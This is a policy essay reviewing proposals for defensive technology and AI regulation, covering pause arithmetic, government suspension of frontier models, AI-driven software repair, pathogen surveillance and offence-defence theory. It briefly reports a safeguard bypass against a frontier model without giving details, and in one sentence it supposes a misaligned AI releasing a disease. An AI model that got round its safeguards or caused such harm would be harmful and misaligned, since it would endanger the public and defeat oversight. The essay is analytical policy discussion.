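Supporters of this view launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, and it started with more than $100 million from Andreessen's investment firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set out to discourage AI regulation and backed overriding state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a similar measure from a budget bill.

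Hashim and Irwin found that the PAC was in trouble by October 2026. It had raised nothing in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff. It had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. These setbacks show that voters don't like the conclusion of the economic argument, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

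IFP agrees with much of the economic argument. It calls American drug approval needlessly onerous and expects conservation groups to delay clean energy with repeated vetoes. But removing rules would not make anyone pay for a treatment that no company can patent. To show how generous markets are, Andreessen's manifesto cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The estimate is also a reason to expect too little innovation, because a company deciding whether to invest will mostly consider its own 2%.

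IFP also replies that companies impose risks on the public without paying for them, and that "no iron law of computer science or economics" makes defences improve as fast as attacks. Winter and Bullock suggest that people who favour a free market in AI usually doubt, without saying so, that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes as important to armies as Winter and Bullock expect, governments will regulate it whatever economists recommend.

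### What a year of delay costs

IFP notes that half of all children died before adulthood until science and industry changed that, and it says the human costs of stalled progress "need to be balanced against the expected risks" of new technologies. It doesn't weigh the two itself, but readers can make a rough comparison using Jacob Trefethen's estimate that the medical technologies on his list could save 3.6 million lives a year.

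Suppose that a one-year pause delays all of these technologies by one year. The world loses one year of their benefits, or 3.6 million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the reduction in extinction risk that would save the same number on average is:

3.6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00044, or 0.044 percentage points

That is about one chance in 2,300. If the pause lowers the risk of extinction by more than this, it saves more lives than it costs. Whether that sounds easy depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

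| Risk of extinction from AI without a pause | Share of that risk a one-year pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| Less than 0.044% | Even removing all of it would not be enough |

Trefethen's list covers only some of what AI might do for medicine, so the harm from delay could be greater. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, and even if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, the loss would equal only about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Deaths from delay are therefore a weak argument against an effective pause to someone who believes the risk is 10%, but a decisive one to someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand.

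The most doubtful assumption is that a pause on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would delay these medicines at all. Trefethen's technologies mostly need money and people willing to work on them. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that years-long clinical trials delay new drugs more than discovery does. The Future of Life Institute also distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools for health, which it hopes will flourish. A ban that exempted specialised medical models might lead to far fewer than 3.6 million deaths. A cut in computing power like Buterin's soft pause would be more likely to slow medical research, because it would affect the chips researchers use.

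The calculation also counts all lives equally. A malaria vaccine mostly saves small children, who have more years left than the average person, so counting years of life would make delay look worse. Counting only people now alive would make delay look better, since many of the children a future vaccine would save haven't been born yet. Including everyone who might live in later centuries would make extinction so much worse that the 3.6 million would matter little by comparison.

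A pause might not lower the risk, because researchers might waste the time or a less careful developer might use it to catch up. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent another disaster, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. If they are right, a pause could lead to deaths and also increase the risk.

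### Which restrictions IFP accepts

IFP supports some restrictions, including export controls and checks on DNA orders. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for DNA-synthesis companies to check both sequences and customers. Such checks are appealing in large part because they place little burden on honest researchers.

IFP objects to requiring a license for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, an approach it considers brittle. Winter and Bullock explain that as computing gets cheaper and small models improve, a threshold that once covered only the most dangerous systems soon misses some of them. Like Buterin, they give the example of SB 1047 and DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's widely cited cost of about $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model.

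Their solution is to let an agency define which models count and update the definition regularly. That would remove much of the brittleness, but it would still be the kind of top-down control IFP dislikes. Export controls on chips have a similar weakness, since they matter less as developers learn to do more with less computing power. IFP still supports them because it thinks they gain time.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework on frontier models, with a clause stating that it did not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, an American company, to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone.

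The government was apparently concerned about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access at the start of July, after the government lifted the controls.

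OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval before releasing the model widely. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but would not publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concluded that the framework was voluntary "in name only". Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, pointed out in Lawfare in October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The centre-left and the market-friendly right largely agree about this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already complained in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence.

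This system avoids the brittleness of a fixed threshold, but only because officials can decide each case as they like. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. The system is some of the best recent evidence for the accelerationists' claim that governments steer badly, which is awkward for IFP because it wants the same government to do more steering.

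The order also held back defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that they were eager to use Mythos to find and patch flaws before attackers had anything as good. If the danger had been serious, cutting off the public might have protected the adaptation buffer, but it would have made sense to let people repairing software keep using the model. The limited release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners was closer to this approach.

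### Two nearby positions

Winter and Bullock published *Radical Optionality* in April 2026, two months before the Fable order, and warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily in a crisis. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. This preparation means requiring AI companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts and helping companies guard against theft. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and cited the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an example.

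Winter and Bullock share IFP's dislike of early, rigid rules and also want stronger security for American AI. But they draw a more cautious lesson from the failures of forecasting. They want a government that can choose well later, while IFP wants to choose particular defences and start building them. The two approaches are easy to combine, and a government with more expertise would also be better at choosing projects. Neither approach gives a government much to do if a dangerous superintelligence arrives before the government has finished preparing, although Winter and Bullock's would at least improve the chance of some warning.

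Kapoor and colleagues come closer to sharing IFP's interest in institutions. They consider AI transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They respond to slow clinical trials by asking how to make drug testing faster, which is almost exactly how IFP approaches research grants. They also want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience, society's ability to cope with harm, the most neglected.

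If institutions adopt AI slowly, there is more time to prepare, and the argument about having only one chance loses much of its force. But slow adoption delays defences too. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to replace its insecure software, and criminals can use new models to attack it in the meantime.

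## Whether defences can be built before the threats arrive

In its foreword, IFP relies on defence alone for cybersecurity but adds nonproliferation for the parts of biology that favour the attacker. It treats them differently because defenders can use AI on software as quickly as attackers can, whereas the worst pandemics would spread faster than defenders could deploy flexible vaccines and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light. Events in 2026 suggest that IFP was right about how fast AI can write software fixes but too optimistic about how fast people install them.

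### Repairing software

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes that a nonprofit reduce memory errors by translating 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can read or change parts of a computer's memory that they shouldn't touch, and attackers use these errors to crash the machine or run their own code on it. Memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust enforces strict rules on memory before a program runs, so translating old code into Rust removes most of these errors.

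Programmers have tried many remedies that take less work than translating programs. Wallach (2026) listed a dozen in a conference keynote, from better training to bombarding programs with random inputs, under the heading "We've tried everything!" Translation by hand was too much work, since even a moderately sized C program would typically take several person-years.

The economic case for fixing software flaws with AI is strong. Bradley and Sastry assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws and that each exploited flaw causes $4.8 million in damage, so the average flaw costs 0.005 × $4.8 million = $24,000. Fixing one costs about $3,000, so the work would pay for itself even if their estimate of the damage were several times too high. But the volunteers who maintain the code don't bear most of the losses.

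AI has since become much better at this work. Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, in July 2026, how he had moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, out of the language Zig. With one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude, the port of about 535,000 lines took 11 days. That is roughly a hundred times the length that IEEE Spectrum's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* gives as the limit for reliable translation. At Sumner's pace, 100 million lines would take one engineer:

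100 million ÷ 535,000 × 11 ≈ 2,060 days

Ten engineers could finish the Great Refactor in about seven months. This estimate is optimistic because it is based on Bun, a single program with an active team, while the refactor would cover many separate libraries, some run by volunteers who don't know Rust. Checking that each translation behaves like the original would probably take longer than producing it.

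IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), by Miles Brundage, covers flaws of every kind and would cost $2.4 billion over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would pay for using the newest models to find and fix flaws in open-source code. The other $1 billion would fund AI tools that help hospitals, power companies and similar organisations install the fixes. Brundage also wants AI companies to give defenders early access to new models and at least $1 billion a year of free or cheap usage for five years.

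In April 2026 Anthropic did part of this without waiting for the government. It restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was good at hacking, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Digital Watch's *Project Glasswing unites tech firms for AI-driven cyber defence* reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits, and that decades of testing had missed some of the flaws the model found. The credits are a tenth of what Brundage wanted from the industry each year, but defenders got them before the public could use the model.

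In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is awkward for defenders, who need to find flaws that nobody knows about, while an attacker can often exploit a published one. A working exploit does at least show defenders which repairs are most urgent.

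A repair also protects nobody until someone installs it. Brundage reports that critical security updates for American hospital equipment take 491 days on average, about 16 months. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI, cites a British government finding that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If both figures hold, the adaptation buffer ends nine to twelve months before the average hospital has installed the fix. Publishing a fix can increase the danger in the meantime, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

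CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that attackers will outpace repairs if defenders keep working at human speed. Bradley and Sastry admit that their project does little about slow updating. The second half of Patchlight would address this by giving every administrator an AI assistant that suggests how to fit a new patch into the existing system. That may be the more valuable half, since a programme for selected organisations can't give every small hospital this help.

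### A replacement that already existed

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They are withholding their techniques and haven't named the affected algorithms. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards.

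Those standards are a good example of a defence built in advance. The US standards agency began looking for them in 2016 and published the first in 2024, because it expected quantum computers to break the older methods eventually. AI found weaknesses in some of the older methods before quantum computers could break them, and the new standards are useful against that threat too.

But most of the switching was still to be done. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished, and they moved their own deadline up to the first half of 2027. Three days before their announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.

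Withholding the techniques gives everyone else time to catch up. But it is also a form of nonproliferation, and IFP had hoped that defence alone might be enough in this field. Withholding may not work for long, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same.

### Detecting a new pathogen

Standard laboratory tests look for the genes of particular known pathogens, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software matches the fragments to known organisms, and AI models can examine those that don't match. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national system and publishing the data quickly, as the government does with weather radar data.

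The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, would receive $80 million of this. Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports would cost $44 million, aircraft wastewater sampling at six airports $10 million, and samples from patients who tested negative for known infections $26 million. Grimm's simulations suggest that the swabs would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, or about one in 6,700. They suggest that wastewater sampling, which covers a different set of pathogens, would detect a new one before it had infected 0.04%.

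A smaller system is already running. Grimm's group, now called SecureBio Detection, belongs to a network of laboratories that sequence city wastewater. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio (2026) reported in March that the network had published 1.3 trillion sequence fragments, and that its own staff had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston. AI models now review suspicious sequences first, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

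The network has detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio notes that nobody knows how many cases the network missed. Measles is also easier to recognise than a new virus, because software can match it to a known genome.

Speed is still a problem. Grimm wants results from wastewater within 48 hours, but the network's fastest time from collecting a sample to alerting a health department was seven days. SecureBio thinks it could reach five days, and eventually three with a lot more money. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about fivefold during a seven-day wait and twofold during a three-day one.

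Officials also have to know what to do with a warning. The Center for Health Security (2026) points out that they have no standard framework for deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is worrying or how to respond. Some defences avoid this difficulty because they work before anyone has identified the pathogen. *Five Things* describes the Intercept Initiative, for which Stripe, Anthropic, OpenAI and other backers have put up $500 million. It will fund cleaner indoor air and preventive treatments that work against many respiratory infections.

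Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity, is more hopeful about defence than IFP. In an interview with Wiblin, he called access controls useful but insufficient, and doubted that safeguards on AI models would hold up in the long run. He considers defensive acceleration more robust than either. But he also argues, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, that its supporters need a more specific strategy. His argument still leaves a reason for access controls, since even temporary ones would give people time to install air filters.

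### One balance or many

In his July 2026 essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, Conrad Kunadu defines the offence-defence balance as the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. He argues that it depends on who is fighting, where, and what the attacker wants. He rejects treating the balance as a property of a technology, as people do when they say that biology "favours the attacker".

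Kunadu imagines two hostile countries. When Countryland attacks, it has to spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace spends on stopping it. This ratio of 3:1 favours the defender. When Nationplace attacks, it spends only $1 for every $6 that Countryland needs for defence, and 1:6 favours the attacker. Multiplying the two gives what he calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2

A result of 1:2 is below one, so the conflict as a whole favours attack. Countryland has to outspend its rival by three to one when attacking and by six to one when defending, so it is at a disadvantage either way but less so when it attacks. Nationplace has an advantage either way, and a larger one when it attacks. Both therefore have a reason to strike first, even though one of the two ratios looks safe.

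Better defences can correct this. If Countryland fortified its borders until the second ratio was 1:1, the compound balance would become 3:1. But Kunadu adds a third country, which has a biological weapon and has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The new fortifications would remove that fear. The story is contrived, but it shows how a defence against one enemy can make another more dangerous.

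The compound balance matters most when either side might attack first, as the United States and China might. A hospital won't attack a ransomware gang, so only one ratio matters in that case. Kunadu accepts that it is just as clear who the defender is when the attacker is a lone bioterrorist.

It also matters who receives a defence. Suppose that a new one doubles the cost of attacking any country that has it:

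| Who has the new defence | Countryland attacks | Nationplace attacks | Compound balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3:1 | 1:6 | 1:2, favours attack |
| Countryland only | 3:1 | 1:3 | 1:1, even |
| Both | 6:1 | 1:3 | 2:1, favours defence |

The Great Refactor is closest to the last row, because any country can use free software. Stronger security for only American AI is closer to the middle row. Kunadu still sees promise in some defensive technology, especially in biology, but he thinks people worried about catastrophes rely on such technology too much and give too little attention to diplomacy and to institutions that can investigate threats.

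Scholars of war have argued about these ideas for nearly fifty years, and *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) still asks whether a meaningful balance between offence and defence exists.

### Cheap weapons and long history

Buterin's d/acc depends on many people protecting themselves, but a cheap weapon in many hands has to succeed only once. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cause a catastrophe and that defences stop each attempt with 99.9% probability. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

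1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. This is a good reason to combine defence with nonproliferation in biology, since defence reduces the success rate of attempts and nonproliferation reduces their number.

Supporters of defence can reply that defences don't have to stop every attack. Clean air and vaccines can end an outbreak if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. An automatic update can protect a million computers after the first break-in. But neither helps much if an attack does all its damage at once.

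Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote the Launch Sequence's proposal for a peptide database, doubts that technology shifts the balance between attack and defence much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, he observes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that helps only attack or only defence changes little.

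*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* makes a related argument about substitutes. If the price of oil doubles from $100 to $200, a plastics maker can switch to vegetable oil at $150, so its costs rise by less than the price of oil. Similarly, Bradley and Sastry expect attackers who can no longer exploit memory errors to turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, so removing 70% of the flaws in a program would prevent far fewer than 70% of the attacks on it.

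Tabarrok's critics reply that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Cannons did end the advantage of castles, and a society conquered during a brief period of easy attack gains nothing if the balance later recovers. His explanation also does not fit a misaligned AI well, since the AI would not need to defend itself against a disease it released.

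Past stability may also be partly due to defensive work. Companies and governments kept spending on computer security as computers got cheaper, and hackers might have done much better without that spending. If so, Tabarrok's evidence supports building defences but offers little reason to expect that any of them will give defenders a permanent advantage.

### What became of the proposals

When IFP reported on its proposals in January 2026, three of the first four successes it listed were in science. The X-Labs proposal had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. A new philanthropic fund would buy technical documents from drug companies, following *Biotech's Lost Archive*. A bill based on *The Replication Engine* was in preparation.

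The Great Refactor was the only security project among the four. Bradley had won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore setting up a nonprofit, but these were far short of $100 million. The government had some involvement in security through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where Patrick Shafto was building tools for formal mathematics.

The White House has since gone further. By July 2026 it had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for repairing flaws that AI finds in open-source software. Gold Eagle resembles the first half of Brundage's Patchlight proposal, though there is no sign that the proposal led to it. Brundage had asked for the first $100 million to be distributed before the end of 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos, but Gold Eagle came about three months after that announcement.

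Philanthropy has paid for much of the progress on pathogens. Grimm's group, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), received $3.03 million from Open Philanthropy to expand wastewater sequencing. Congress has since given the CDC's genetic sequencing programme its first increase since 2023, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Applauds Congress for Supporting Science in FY26 Funding*. The CDC's 2027 budget request also includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry, which is close to what Grimm wanted, but Congress has not yet approved the money. In May the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported that money for the agency's existing wastewater network would run out unless Congress provided more.

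The CDC's wider budget follows a similar pattern. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (Sekar and DeBoth, 2026) describes core funding that has been roughly flat since 2023, with large one-off sums after emergencies such as COVID-19. One-off emergency funding also paid for Operation Warp Speed, but it is a bad way to pay for an early warning system.

Governments can do better than this. In the month the Launch Sequence appeared, the UK government (2025) was already paying for a project to detect pathogens in wastewater. The National Science Foundation took up X-Labs within six months, perhaps because funding research is already its job, while several of the security proposals needed new money to defend against attacks that hadn't happened yet. The post-quantum standards show that a US agency can also prepare for an attack far in the future, but the agency took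 eight years to publish the first of them.
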